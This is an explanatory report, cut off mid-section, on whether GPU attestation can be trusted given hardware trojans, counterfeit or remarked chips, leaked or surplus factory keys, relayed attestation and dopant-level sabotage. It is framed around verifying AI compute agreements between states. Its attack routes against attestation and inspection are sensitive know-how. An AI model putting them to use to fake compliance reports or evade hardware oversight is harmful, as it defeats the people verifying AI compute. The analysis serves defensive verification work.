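# Hardware trojans and counterfeit chips: can attestation be trusted if the chip cannot?

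## What does attestation take for granted about the chip?

Attestation lets a chip prove to someone at a distance what it is and what software it has loaded. The chip signs a statement with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and the other party, the verifier, checks the signature and reads the statement. Cloud customers use attestation before they send confidential data to a rented processor, as evidence that the processor is real and that the data centre's owner has not loaded spying software onto it. NVIDIA brought the technique to its accelerators, the processors built for AI computation, with the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, call this the first commercial scheme of its kind for GPUs. A government could use the same mechanism to check what a rival's accelerators are running,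 and so whether the rival is keeping to an agreement about AI.

Attestation relies on a small part of the chip, the root of trust, which holds the secret key and makes the first measurements. Each stage of the chip's start-up checks the next, but no earlier stage can check the root. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, define the root as the final authority, which users trust without a further check. Hardware trojans and counterfeit chips put that trust in doubt. A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit. A counterfeit chip is one sold under a false claim about its type, grade, age, maker or authorisation.

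### One attestation from start to finish

In the factory, NVIDIA burns a device key into each H100. This secret signing key is unique to the chip and is stored in fuses, which are memory cells that can be written only once. According to Gu and colleagues, only one small processor inside the GPU, the SEC2, can read the key. NVIDIA states in its H100 white paper that it keeps the public half of the key pair and destroys all its copies of the private half during manufacture. Outsiders must trust the company on this, since a deletion leaves nothing to inspect.

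NVIDIA then issues a certificate for the key, a signed document that ties the key's public half to a particular GPU. This is the fourth certificate in a chain of five. The first three belong to NVIDIA's root authority, the GPU model and the provisioning authority, in that order, and the fifth is for the key that signs the reports. The GPU supplies the last two certificates and its driver software supplies the first three. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier discards the one it receives and uses its own copy. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

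Each time the GPU starts, it measures its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. It does this by computing a hash of each piece of firmware, a short string of bits that changes if even one bit of the input does. The chip mixes its fused secret with some of these hashes to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device key. If the GPU started with different firmware, it would derive a different attestation key.

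The verifier first sends the GPU a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU must include in its report before signing. An attacker cannot reuse an old report because it contains an old number. NVIDIA's own verification service also stores each number and the device that answered it for 24 hours, and rejects repeats. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions.

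The verifier uses those version numbers to fetch the matching reference values, a list of hashes that NVIDIA has computed and signed, and compares the two lists record by record. A single mismatch fails the GPU unless the verifier's policy makes an exception for a known deviation. If everything matches, the GPU is "assumed to be in an expected state", according to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI models on confidential hardware, and the user may start using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same logic for the generation after the H100. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the GPU withholds the keys for its encrypted sessions until the certificate chain is verified.

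### Three assumptions behind the signature

The cryptography in GPU attestation proves that a holder of a private key certified by NVIDIA signed a particular list of hashes after seeing a particular random number. NVIDIA tells customers that attestation "Cryptographically proves GPU hardware is genuine", but to conclude that the GPU is genuine and runs the listed firmware, a verifier must also assume three things about the silicon.

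One assumption is that the device key is secret and exists nowhere else. An ordinary computer with a copy of the key can fill in the hashes from NVIDIA's reference list and produce a report that no verifier could tell from the GPU's own.

The verifier also assumes that the key is in the die NVIDIA issued it to (the die is the piece of silicon inside the package that carries the circuit). The certificate covers a key and an identity but doesn't physically describe the die. If a factory loads a valid key into the wrong die, or a thief moves the key to another die, the whole certificate chain remains intact.

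Finally, the die has to match its design. This assumption is the easiest to miss because the chip does not examine its own circuits, though the word "measurement" suggests that it does. In an invented example, an attacker adds gates beside the circuit that assembles the report. Some of these gates detect the trigger, the condition that switches a hardware trojan on, which here is the arrival of a particular 128-bit pattern from outside. The rest carry out the payload, which is what the trojan does once it is on. Here it lets unapproved firmware run and gives the signing circuit a stored set of approved hashes.

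If a verifier attests this GPU before the pattern has ever arrived, the firmware hashes match the reference values because the firmware is identical to what NVIDIA released. The fused secret and the hashes that the chip mixes with it are also unchanged, so the attestation key is correct and the signature verifies. The records cover firmware and configuration, and the reference lists cover drivers and firmware, so neither covers the extra gates. The report looks the same after the pattern arrives, even though it is then false.

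In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) built a back door of this sort into Ibex, a small processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. The back door gives a program privileges it should not have. To build it, they swapped standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble digital designs, for cells that look alike but compute something different. A hash of the processor's software would not reveal the swap. The security processors inside the H100 are also RISC-V designs, but NVIDIA has not published them, and success on Ibex does not show that the same swap would work there.

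NVIDIA does not claim to cover this case. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats outside the scheme's scope. They also concede that an operator who has just started a server is still trusting the hardware vendors to have done "the right thing", and they offer attestation as the way to confirm it. This works as a defence against a shipper who replaced the firmware in transit, but it is circular as a defence against the vendor or its foundry, because the vendor's own chip produces the evidence and the verifier checks it against the vendor's own reference values.

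Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University could not determine which processor inside the GPU performs the attestation. A talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference points to one processor, the company's patents point to another, and the internals are closed. The researchers conclude that this makes no difference for security, since both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a cloud customer, who trusts the boundary anyway, but an outsider inspecting an opened chip under a microscope would first have to know which processor to examine.

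### From source code to server board

Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues divide a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life, in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a June 2025 white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They hold that an attacker can add a trojan circuit during design, integration or manufacturing, but at no later stage.

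Design starts as source code that describes what the circuit should do. Most companies write only part of the design themselves and buy the rest as finished blocks from other firms. Design software turns the combined design into a network of standard cells and then into a layout file, which describes the geometry of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII. An employee of the design house, the supplier of a bought-in block, or whoever controls the design software can alter the design at this stage. The alteration ends up in the layout file, so comparing the finished chip with that file would not reveal it.

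Most chip designers own no advanced factory, so they then send the layout file to a foundry, which makes chips from other companies' designs. The foundry turns the file into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and uses them to print many copies of the die onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Dorschel and colleagues list several possible attackers at this stage: an interceptor who changes the file in transit, an intruder in the foundry's file storage or submission portal, a rogue process engineer, or the foundry as a whole. A single person with access to the file can swap one cell for another, and everyone who handles it afterward then helps manufacture the altered chip without knowing it. A wholly malicious foundry can alter the silicon in almost any way, even by changing the doping, the impurities that make a transistor work.

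Testers then check that each die works to specification. They cannot add a circuit, but Rekhi and colleagues treat testing as critical because a corrupt or careless tester can let an altered die through.

The manufacturer then loads the device key as part of what the NIST paper calls provisioning. Whoever runs the loading equipment can keep a copy of a key or put a valid key into the wrong die, so the first two assumptions can fail here without a trojan. This work may happen away from headquarters. For its switch trays, which connect GPUs to one another, NVIDIA documents certifying authorities at the manufacturing-facility level that issue device identities directly. Its public description of the GPU scheme says only that the key goes into the fuses during manufacture.

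Packaging encloses the die and connects it to other components; on an H100, the package also contains the memory. Rekhi and colleagues count packaging as part of manufacturing, before testing and key loading. A packaging firm can substitute a different die or print a false label on the package. The server maker then mounts the package on a board with other parts, which may include a second security chip, made by Microchip, that checks the GPU's first firmware before it runs. At this stage, an attacker can replace firmware, which attestation should catch, or add a component that intercepts data on the wires between the processor and GPU. Encryption on that link is meant to prevent such eavesdropping. At the end of the chip's life, dealers may resell it inside new hardware.

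Rekhi and colleagues also consider collusion between people at different stages. They rate the danger of a trojan from 0 to 10, giving a 10 when the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude. The rating drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They rank the designer as the most dangerous because someone who knows the circuit well can choose a trigger so rare that nobody sets it off by accident, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect. Collusion also means more trojans, and a better chance that one escapes notice.

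These numbers rank the combinations by judgement, and the authors say that the scale does not measure how much worse one combination is than another. The ranking also depends on which attacks are considered. The cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues describe adds no hardware to the layout, and a single foundry employee could carry it out, so the argument for ranking the manufacturer below the designer does not hold for it.

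### Who would tamper, and what for

The people who could alter a chip would gain different things from doing so. Suppose two states agree to limit the computation each uses to train AI models. Each installs firmware that records the jobs its accelerators run, and the other state reads the record through attestation.

The chip's maker, or a government that can compel the maker, has the most options. If its own state is bound by the limit, it wants accelerators that under-report at home. If the rival has bought its accelerators, it may want a way to read what they compute or to switch them off. It can invent an identity without a trojan, because it runs the root authority and can certify any key, including one that belongs to no GPU. In NVIDIA's scheme, the company also decides which certificates count as revoked and which firmware hashes count as good. NVIDIA presents storing the reference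 values outside the customer's infrastructure as a strength, because a compromised data centre cannot alter them there. This protects a verifier against the data centre but requires it to trust NVIDIA.

The owner of the chips wants to train more than the agreement allows while every report looks clean. A copy of the device key would help most, because a computer could then keep answering attestation requests in place of a GPU that runs forbidden jobs or has left the building. Commercial attestation already treats the owner of the host machine as an enemy. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the adversary may control the operating system, tamper with traffic between processor and GPU, install other firmware and pull the GPU out of its slot. The model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the chip's internal connections, on the grounds that such work is difficult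 and likely to destroy the silicon. That may well deter a criminal with one stolen GPU, but a state that owns thousands of accelerators can ruin many of them while it learns.

An interceptor is a third party to the sale who briefly gets hold of the design files or the goods in transit. It might be a foreign intelligence service that wants to listen in, or to make an honest state look like a cheat so that the agreement collapses. A dealer who swaps in inferior parts for profit does similar damage with no interest in the agreement. Because interceptors lose access once the shipment moves on, they need a change that works without them or that they can trigger remotely.

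People in these roles can also work together. A foundry engineer who plants a trojan never gets to use the finished accelerator, but can tell its owner what the trigger is. The owner, who could not have added the circuit, can then let inspectors attest the chip as often as they like and switch the trojan on after they leave.

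## Can a counterfeit or remarked chip pass attestation?

A counterfeit chip passes attestation if it can sign with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Many counterfeits cannot. For example, a graphics card with a piece of plastic in place of its processor has no key. But a worn-out GPU sold as new is also a counterfeit, and it passes because the die is genuine and its key still works. A government that wants to know what a rival's accelerators are doing can tolerate worn-out chips, but is more worried about a device that signs with a key belonging to another chip or to no chip.

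### The kinds of counterfeit

Azarian (2022), in *AS6171 Overview for ANSI Meeting*, lists seven kinds of counterfeit that the electronics industry's main test standard covers. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) defines the same seven and puts recycled parts at more than 80% of the counterfeit market. The table below shows how NVIDIA's GPU attestation scheme would handle each kind, as well as dummies, which contain no working die. It assumes that the verifier requires attestation and that the counterfeiter has not obtained another chip's key. The results follow from the scheme's design, not from tests on counterfeit accelerators.

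| Kind | What the buyer gets | Attestation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked | An older or inferior die with the label of a better one | Fails | The die has no accepted key, or its certificate identifies the true model |
| Recycled | A used die sold as new | Passes | The die and key are genuine, and the report does not cover age or wear |
| Out of specification | A die that failed the maker's tests | Fails if the maker rejected it before key loading | A die that fails a later test may already hold a valid key |
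| Overproduced | A die made beyond the number ordered | Passes only if someone loaded a certified key | With such a key, it looks the same as an authorised chip |
| Cloned | A copy made from a stolen or reconstructed design | Fails | The layout file contains no device keys, because the maker burns a different one into each finished chip |
| Tampered | A die with a hardware trojan | Passes | The key is genuine, and the hashes cover firmware, not circuits |
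| Falsely documented | A part with forged papers | Passes if the die is genuine | The verifier checks signatures, not papers |
| Dummy | A package or server with no working die | Fails | Nothing inside can sign |

A verifier can miss a remarked chip if it checks only that the signature is valid. Suppose a dealer relabels a certified GPU as a more expensive model. The GPU then produces a valid report about the cheaper model. The verifier can catch the fraud only by comparing the model certificate in NVIDIA's certificate chain with the model the dealer promised.

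Attestation also reveals little about the board around the die. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a buyer of two second-hand H100 plug-in cards found that both reported the wrong device number, the one for the version that NVIDIA mounts on a server module. They also had warranty stickers that the buyer did not expect on a factory-sealed card. A respondent recommended attestation and said that success would show, "to a degree of certainty", that the chip was a real H100, but that an H100 die moved from a server module to a plug-in card would also pass. This is one forum reply and not a statement of company policy, but it fits the scheme's design, since the certificate does not cover the card. Few second-hand buyers will run the check because, according to the reply, it requires a server processor with its own confidential-computing mode, a special software set-up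 and NVIDIA's attestation tools.

The potential supply of recycled accelerators is large. Notebookcheck reports that many H100s and their predecessors, A100s, have run at full load for years in Chinese data centres and now need repair, and that one repair firm set up a separate subsidiary for this work in late 2024. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repair shops in China that salvage components from broken boards of export-controlled GPUs. Some rebuild the cards with more memory than NVIDIA's own versions have. This work is counterfeiting only if someone hides the chip's history from the buyer. The repairs matter for an agreement that counts accelerators, because a broken board is poor evidence that its die has stopped working. An owner could declare a board scrapped, move its die to a new board and use it where no inspector thinks to ask for an attestation report.

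Evidence of overproduction is hard to interpret. Akhoundov, in *2025 Annual Report*, describes how the connector maker Omnetics learned that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had ever made. The surplus could have come from unauthorised production runs or from clones. It might also not have existed, since some dealers offer parts they don't have. ACM Queue recounts how the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a fictitious company in 2011 and asked online vendors for part numbers that matched no real component. The GAO received at least 40 offers from vendors in China, and a handful of vendors delivered something.

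### Fake graphics cards and dummy servers

The best-documented GPU counterfeits of 2025 and 2026 are fakes of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer card. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* covers a 2025 case in which only one of the four cards was real. According to TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026), the other three contained dies from the older RTX 3080 or 3090. Counterfeiters can profit from this swap because the older die and its memory layout look enough like the RTX 4090's to pass at a glance.

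The relabelling has since become more careful. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM* describes a card that reached an American repair shop in 2026 because computers did not detect it. Someone had shaved the memory chips and polished the processor, then engraved both with convincing new markings. The technician missed the fraud until he looked under a microscope, where the position of some dots and the layout of the surrounding capacitors suggested an RTX 3080 or 3090. He believes that only a factory could have done the work, but he bases this on its quality, not on evidence of where the card came from.

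Other sellers supply cards with no working die. In June 2026 a Chinese hardware dealer said he had paid 1,500 yuan, about $221, for a used RTX 4090 that turned out to have a plastic processor and fake memory chips. A code in its markings implied that it was made in 2030. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* described a card with a dummy processor package that the counterfeiters had soldered to the board with a proper grid of contacts. Its memory was a slower type than the RTX 4090 uses.

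These are all consumer cards, and the RTX 4090 lacks the attestation that the H100 offers, so their buyers could not have asked for a signed report. The evidence comes from repairers who each examined a few suspicious cards, so it doesn't show how common counterfeits are. Two of the dummies sold cheaply as used or broken goods, which buyers don't expect to see demonstrated, so Tom's Hardware advises asking for proof that a card works. Such proof would expose a plastic die at once, but might not expose an older die that runs.

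The trade in AI hardware may supply some of the raw material for counterfeits. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* reports that, for years, people have removed processors and memory from gaming cards and fitted them to new boards for AI data centres. Export restrictions have created a grey market for these boards. The nearly empty gaming cards are sometimes sold too.

The documented deceptions in data centres involve false identities more than false dies. The largest is described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which announced an indictment in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that three men arranged to send servers with export-controlled GPUs on to China. When the manufacturer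 came to audit the stock in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed it some of the thousands of non-working replica servers they had staged.

They then allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for inspectors from the US Department of Commerce. According to the indictment, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between boxes and machines. These remain allegations, although The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) says a broker has pleaded guilty in New York in a $2.5 billion case about diverted NVIDIA servers. In an earlier episode, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Asks Super Micro Computer (SMCI) To Investigate How Its Chips Were* relayed a report by The Information that users in China had forged server serial numbers to evade the export rules.

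An inspector who reads a sticker learns only what is printed on it. If the inspectors had demanded a signed report from every GPU in the warehouse, a disconnected dummy could not have produced one. The conspirators would have needed to connect each dummy to something that could sign.

### What the incident counts cover

ERAI, an organisation that collects reports of suspect electronic parts from industry, publishes the most recent public counts. It recorded 768 suspect or faulty parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* gives 1,055 for 2024, but 248 of those came from a single batch of counterfeit fans that the US government reported in May. The 2025 count was 748. Without the fans, the count changed little over the four years.

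ERAI's total also includes parts that may only be defective. Akhoundov classes about 69% of the 2025 reports as suspect counterfeits and the rest as parts that failed to meet their specification for another or an unknown reason. Obsolete parts made up 60% of all reports, as one would expect if counterfeiters fill gaps that manufacturers have left, but 36% of the reported parts were still in production. The most frequently reported type was programmable logic, chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase, and the top brand was Xilinx, which makes them. Super Micro Computer, a maker of AI servers, appeared in the reports for the first time in 2025.

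World semiconductor sales rose by more than 25% in 2025 while reports to ERAI fell. Akhoundov suggests that high-end AI parts drove about 35% of the growth and that their complexity and the controls on their sale make them harder to counterfeit. That is plausible, but the difference could also reflect who files the reports. Independent distributors and test laboratories, which mostly see parts from the open market, filed about 80% of the 2025 reports. Component makers filed 4% and equipment makers less than 1%. A data-centre operator that buys accelerators directly from the manufacturer or its partners would seldom send one to a distributor or test laboratory, so a counterfeit accelerator could easily go unreported.

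The US government collects reports of suspect counterfeits through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP). GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* found 526 reports from defence agencies and contractors for fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Defense News' *GAO* (2016) puts the yearly count at just over 250 in 2011, around 125 in 2012, and around or under 50 in each year from 2013 to 2015. Officials told the GAO that attention from Congress had raised reporting in 2011 and 2012, and that better purchasing had helped to lower it afterwards. Because such factors can change the count so much, it is a poor guide to how many counterfeits are in circulation, and these figures are now more than ten years old.

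Estimates of the whole market deserve even less weight. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* repeats a figure of $169 billion for counterfeit integrated circuits. That would equal nearly a third of world semiconductor sales in 2023, which Akhoundov puts at $526 billion. The SRAM paper also says that recycled parts make up more than 80% of the counterfeit market, which is probably more reliable as a ranking of counterfeit types than as a measurement of their share.

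### How laboratories inspect suspect parts

Two standards, AS6081 and AS6171, govern much of this inspection. Both come from SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries. The current revision of AS6081, SAE International's *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023), covers how independent distributors should choose reliable sources, control suspect parts and report incidents. It no longer includes test methods and refers to AS6171 for them, according to SMT Corporation's *AS6081 Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts*.

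AS6171 is for test laboratories. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016) applies when a buyer decides to use parts that it cannot trace back to their maker, or has some other reason for concern. PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for those who accredit laboratories, sets out the procedure:

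1. The laboratory agrees a test plan with the customer. If the customer has not assessed the risk, the laboratory must use at least the test sequence for moderate risk.
2. It draws a sample from the lot, with one sampling plan for lots of up to 200 parts and another for larger ones.
3. It starts with the cheapest and easiest of the effective tests and builds on their results. Every job includes an external visual inspection, even if the customer did not order one.
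4. If it finds a single suspect part, it stops and notifies the customer, who can reject the lot or pay for further tests.
5. It reports its conclusion, along with the kinds of counterfeit defect that its tests cover poorly or not at all.

The visual inspection includes weighing and measuring the part and looking for signs that someone has resurfaced or remarked it. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) lists the other methods. Laboratories can analyse the metal finish on the contacts, take X-ray and acoustic images, open the package to examine the die, measure electrical behaviour, and identify the packaging materials by spectroscopy or by heating them. They can also recover the design from the chip itself.

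According to PJLabs, a single finding can be enough to identify a counterfeit, such as an empty package or the wrong die inside. In other cases, several indicators together may still leave doubt. The laboratory compares the part with an authentic sample or with the limits on its data sheet. If it has neither, it checks whether the parts in the lot are consistent with each other, but that check would miss a lot in which every part has the same flaw. A favourable result means only that the tests performed revealed no evidence of counterfeiting.

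Electrical tests alone miss many counterfeits. In ERAI's 2025 data, 24% of the suspect counterfeits had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. Akhoundov concludes that almost a quarter would have escaped a laboratory that ran no other test. If the remaining parts had no electrical result on record, as the figures suggest, two-thirds of those with a result passed. This share may be too high, because ERAI does not count a part as a suspect counterfeit when electrical failure is the only evidence against it. It may also be too low, because reports often leave out the tests that a part passed, according to Akhoundov. Recycled chips help explain the high pass rate, since many of them still work.

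Physical inspection and attestation therefore catch different things. Scratches, resurfacing and old solder can reveal a recycled GPU that has a valid signature, while a clone with perfect markings still needs a key to pass attestation. Tampered chips are hard for both methods to catch. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), which calculates how well a set of tests detects counterfeits, excludes tampered devices from its scope. A revision is under way to fill this gap. According to Das, it includes new defect definitions and new documents on electron microscopy and on checking the circuit itself, but SAE had not yet released it in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) lists June sessions on the coming changes.

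Stremlau, who speaks for the standards body Trusted Computing Group, argues in *From Compliance Checklists to Cryptographic Evidence* that documents and periodic inspections capture only one moment and often miss digital forms of counterfeiting, such as a forged device identity. The group promotes platform certificates as a remedy. Its *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (2024) describes these as signed parts lists that each company in the supply chain can extend and that a root of trust ties to a particular machine. With such a list, a buyer could notice that an H100 die had moved to a different card. But if the list identifies a component only by its serial number, a substitute with the same number would match, so the important components need their own keys.

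### Surplus and leaked keys at the factory

So far we have assumed that a false device has no genuine key. The factory is the first place it might get one, and the risk depends on where the key is generated. If equipment outside the chip generates the key pair and writes the private key into the chip's fuses, anyone who controls that equipment can save a copy. Alternatively, the chip can generate the pair internally and release only the public key for the manufacturer to certify. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG and Members Offer New Ways to Secure Supply Chain* (2018) describes a similar process for the trusted platform module, a security chip found in many computers. The chip's maker creates a key on the module and then installs a signed credential for it.

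Generating the key inside the chip prevents the loading equipment from copying it, but does not prevent extra keys from being certified. A corrupt operator can create a key pair on an ordinary computer and submit the public key as if it came from a chip. If the certifying authority signs it, the operator can sign attestation reports for a GPU that does not exist. Those reports will never conflict with a genuine chip's, because no genuine chip has the same key.

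The manufacturer can look for surplus certificates by comparing their number with the number of working chips it shipped, but production losses make this comparison less exact. For example, a line might certify keys for 10,000 chips and report that 50 of them broke during later handling. Workers may have destroyed those chips along with their keys, or the operator may have made up the loss, leaving 50 certified chips unaccounted for. The manufacturer can tell the difference only by collecting the broken chips and promptly revoking their certificates.

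A dishonest foundry can run extra wafers, but the extra dies have no certified keys when they come off the line. They can deceive a verifier only if the people who load keys treat them as authorised chips. A manufacturer can therefore make the fraud harder by having different companies make the dies and load the keys, then comparing their counts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Combating Counterfeit Chips* argues more broadly for secure key loading across the supply chain, so that customers can authenticate a chip throughout its life. This would stop an outside counterfeiter, but if the suspect is the manufacturer, or a state that can give it orders, the same system issues the false identity.

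### Keys copied out of genuine chips

A counterfeiter without an accomplice in the factory can try to extract a key from a chip already in use. In 2025 the academic project TEE.fail recovered attestation keys from server processors, which shows that physical possession of current commercial hardware can be enough to forge its attestation reports.

How long a stolen key stays useful depends on which key it is. An H100's attestation key depends on hashes of its firmware, while its device key stays the same. A thief who has only the attestation key can sign reports for the firmware version that produced it. That key becomes useless once the verifier requires a newer version that changes those hashes, because the genuine GPU then derives a new attestation key. A thief with the device key can certify a new attestation key for every version. Requiring frequent firmware updates therefore limits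 the damage from a stolen attestation key but not from a stolen device key.

Each stolen key identifies only one GPU. If a dealer put the same key into a thousand fake cards, they would all attest as the same GPU. An owner who wants to hide the work of a thousand real GPUs needs a thousand keys, which is costly if each extraction takes days of skilled work or destroys the chip. If extraction becomes routine and leaves the chip working, the owner can copy the key of every GPU it has.

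### A genuine chip that answers from elsewhere

A false device without a valid key can pass attestation by using a genuine chip that has one. When the verifier sends its random number, the false device forwards it over a network to a genuine GPU elsewhere, which returns a signed report. The signature, certificates, hashes and random number are all correct, but the report accurately describes the remote GPU rather than the false device.

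A relay like this would suit the fraud alleged in the dummy-server case. Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China while replicas bearing their serial numbers stood in the warehouse. With a network connection, each replica could have forwarded an inspector's attestation request to the GPU it was imitating, and the identity in the reply would have matched the sales records.

A cloud customer can get some protection by encrypting its data so that only the chip that signed the report can read it. The false device then receives data that it cannot use. The relay would have to pass all the work to the genuine GPU as well, so the customer would get the computing it paid for, although the GPU might be in the wrong country. Encryption gives no comparable protection to a government checking a rival's data centre, because the government sends no work of its own and only wants to know which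 chips are there and what they are running.

The security firm Lava found 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs through exposed monitoring pages whose internet addresses pointed to China, The Vanguard USA reported in October 2026. Lava cautioned that a proxy or tunnel could make hardware in one place appear to be in another, so the addresses do not prove where the GPUs are. The pages also showed each GPU's model name and unique identifier to anyone who looked. A fake device can repeat those identifiers, so they are no better proof of identity than a serial-number sticker.

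The verifier can also time the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a relay to a GPU 100 kilometres away adds at least one millisecond to the round trip. The verifier can detect this delay only if the time the GPU takes to assemble and sign a report varies by much less than a millisecond. A relay to the next building adds about a microsecond and would be even harder to detect. An inspector on site can more simply disconnect the machine from every network and query it directly.

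### Keys derived from the silicon itself

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a chip's identity from random manufacturing variation. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell has two inverters connected in a loop, and it settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The inverters are designed to be identical, but no two are exactly alike, so most cells favour one value. The pattern across thousands of cells is nearly the same each time a given chip starts, but it differs from chip to chip even though they all share the same layout.

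The cells start in nearly the same pattern each time, but a single wrong bit in the key makes a signature invalid, so the chip stores correction data when it first creates the key. Suppose that three cells start as 101 and the chip needs to store the key bit 1. It writes the bit three times, as 111, and compares this with the cell pattern, recording 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 010, is the correction data. At a later start, the third cell comes up wrong and the pattern is 100. The chip flips the bit where the correction data has a 1, which gives 110, and takes the majority, so the key bit is again 1. An outsider who reads 010 learns only that the pattern was 101 with key bit 1, or 010 with key bit 0. If both are equally likely, the key bit remains secret. Real designs use longer and more efficient codes on the same principle.

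This helps with two of the assumptions behind attestation. The key does not exist in readable form while the power is off, so an attacker who opens an idle chip cannot read it from fuses. Unlike a fused key, it is also tied to its own die. A thief who loads the correction data into another die will not get the same key, because that die has a different pattern.

The physical variation that a PUF relies on is hard to clone, but the chip must reconstruct the key each time it signs, and an attacker who reads the key at that moment can copy it. The manufacturer must still certify each key, so it can also certify keys from overproduced dies or keys it generated on a computer. A PUF does not stop a relay, because the genuine chip signs as usual. It also does not show that the rest of the die is unaltered. If a die already contained a trojan when the manufacturer enrolled it, the die still has its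 own stable pattern, and the manufacturer will certify it.

Aging and temperature can also flip memory cells. If more cells flip than the error-correcting code can correct, a genuine chip fails attestation. A designer can choose a stronger code, but it needs more cells.

### Revocation and duplicate detection

Once a manufacturer knows that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate, and every verifier that checks for revocation will reject the key. This works well when the key turns up in a batch of fake cards, but not when a state copies keys and never reveals them, because the manufacturer doesn't know which certificates to revoke.

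If keys leak at the factory and the manufacturer cannot tell which ones were copied, it may have to choose between leaving the copied keys valid and revoking the certificate of the authority that issued them all, which would make every genuine GPU under that authority fail attestation too. Revocation also gives the manufacturer a power that its home state could use against a rival state, by having the rival's genuine accelerators declared invalid.

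Semiconductor Engineering describes a "brick" command that could permanently shut down some chips when they are retired, so that nobody can harvest and resell them. But a die on a dead board, which is the kind repair shops recover, cannot receive the command, and an owner that wants to keep its chips can decline to send it. In these cases the manufacturer would also have to revoke the chip's certificate, so that the die could still compute but no longer attest.

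To detect duplicate identities, the verifier keeps a register of every device that has answered and questions all the accelerators under an agreement at about the same time. A state that declares 10,000 accelerators must then show 10,000 different identities, and the verifier can see when a copied key appears in two data centres. NVIDIA's verification service keeps its records of answers for only 24 hours, but a register for an agreement would have to last for years. It would also have to combine the records of all verifiers, because two verifiers who don't share records can each accept the same identity.

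The register can't reveal a copied key if only one holder of the key ever answers, because no duplicate appears. An owner can use keys copied from its GPUs to answer from an ordinary server while the GPUs do forbidden work. The verifier still counts the right number of identities, each in one place, with valid certificates and approved firmware. A ghost GPU with a surplus certificate creates no duplicate either, because there is no original chip. To expose either fraud, the verifier has to go to the data centre, isolate a particular chip and make it sign.

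## How can a change of doping alone sabotage a chip?

An owner who extracts keys from finished chips has to attack them one at a time. A foundry can avoid that work by making chips whose secret numbers it can guess. It can do this without adding gates or wires, by changing only the doping, the impurities that determine how each region of the silicon conducts.

*Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (2009) describes a simpler kind of sabotage involving doping, in which an attacker alters the manufacturing process so that chips wear out within months or a few years. Production tests are too short to reveal this, but the attacker can't predict when a chip will fail and gains nothing except the failure. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues designed two trojans that do more. One weakens a random number generator, and the other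 makes an encryption circuit leak its key.

### How doping fixes a transistor's output

Pure silicon conducts poorly, so foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants. N-type dopants supply spare electrons that carry current. P-type dopants leave gaps where electrons would be, and these gaps carry the current. Where the two types meet, current passes easily in only one direction.

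A transistor has two regions of one type, the source and the drain, inside a larger region of the opposite type, the well. The voltage on a strip above them, the gate, controls whether current flows between the source and the drain. An inverter, one of the simplest standard cells, uses two transistors. The upper one has a p-type source and drain in an n-type well, and connects the output to the supply voltage, which represents 1. The lower one has the types reversed and connects the output to ground, which represents 0. Only one conducts at a time, so the output is the opposite of the input.

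Becker and colleagues make the output a permanent 1 with two changes:

1. In the upper transistor, they use n-type dopant for the source and drain. These regions now match the well around them, so nothing separates them from it. The well has a permanent connection to the supply voltage, and the output now has one too.
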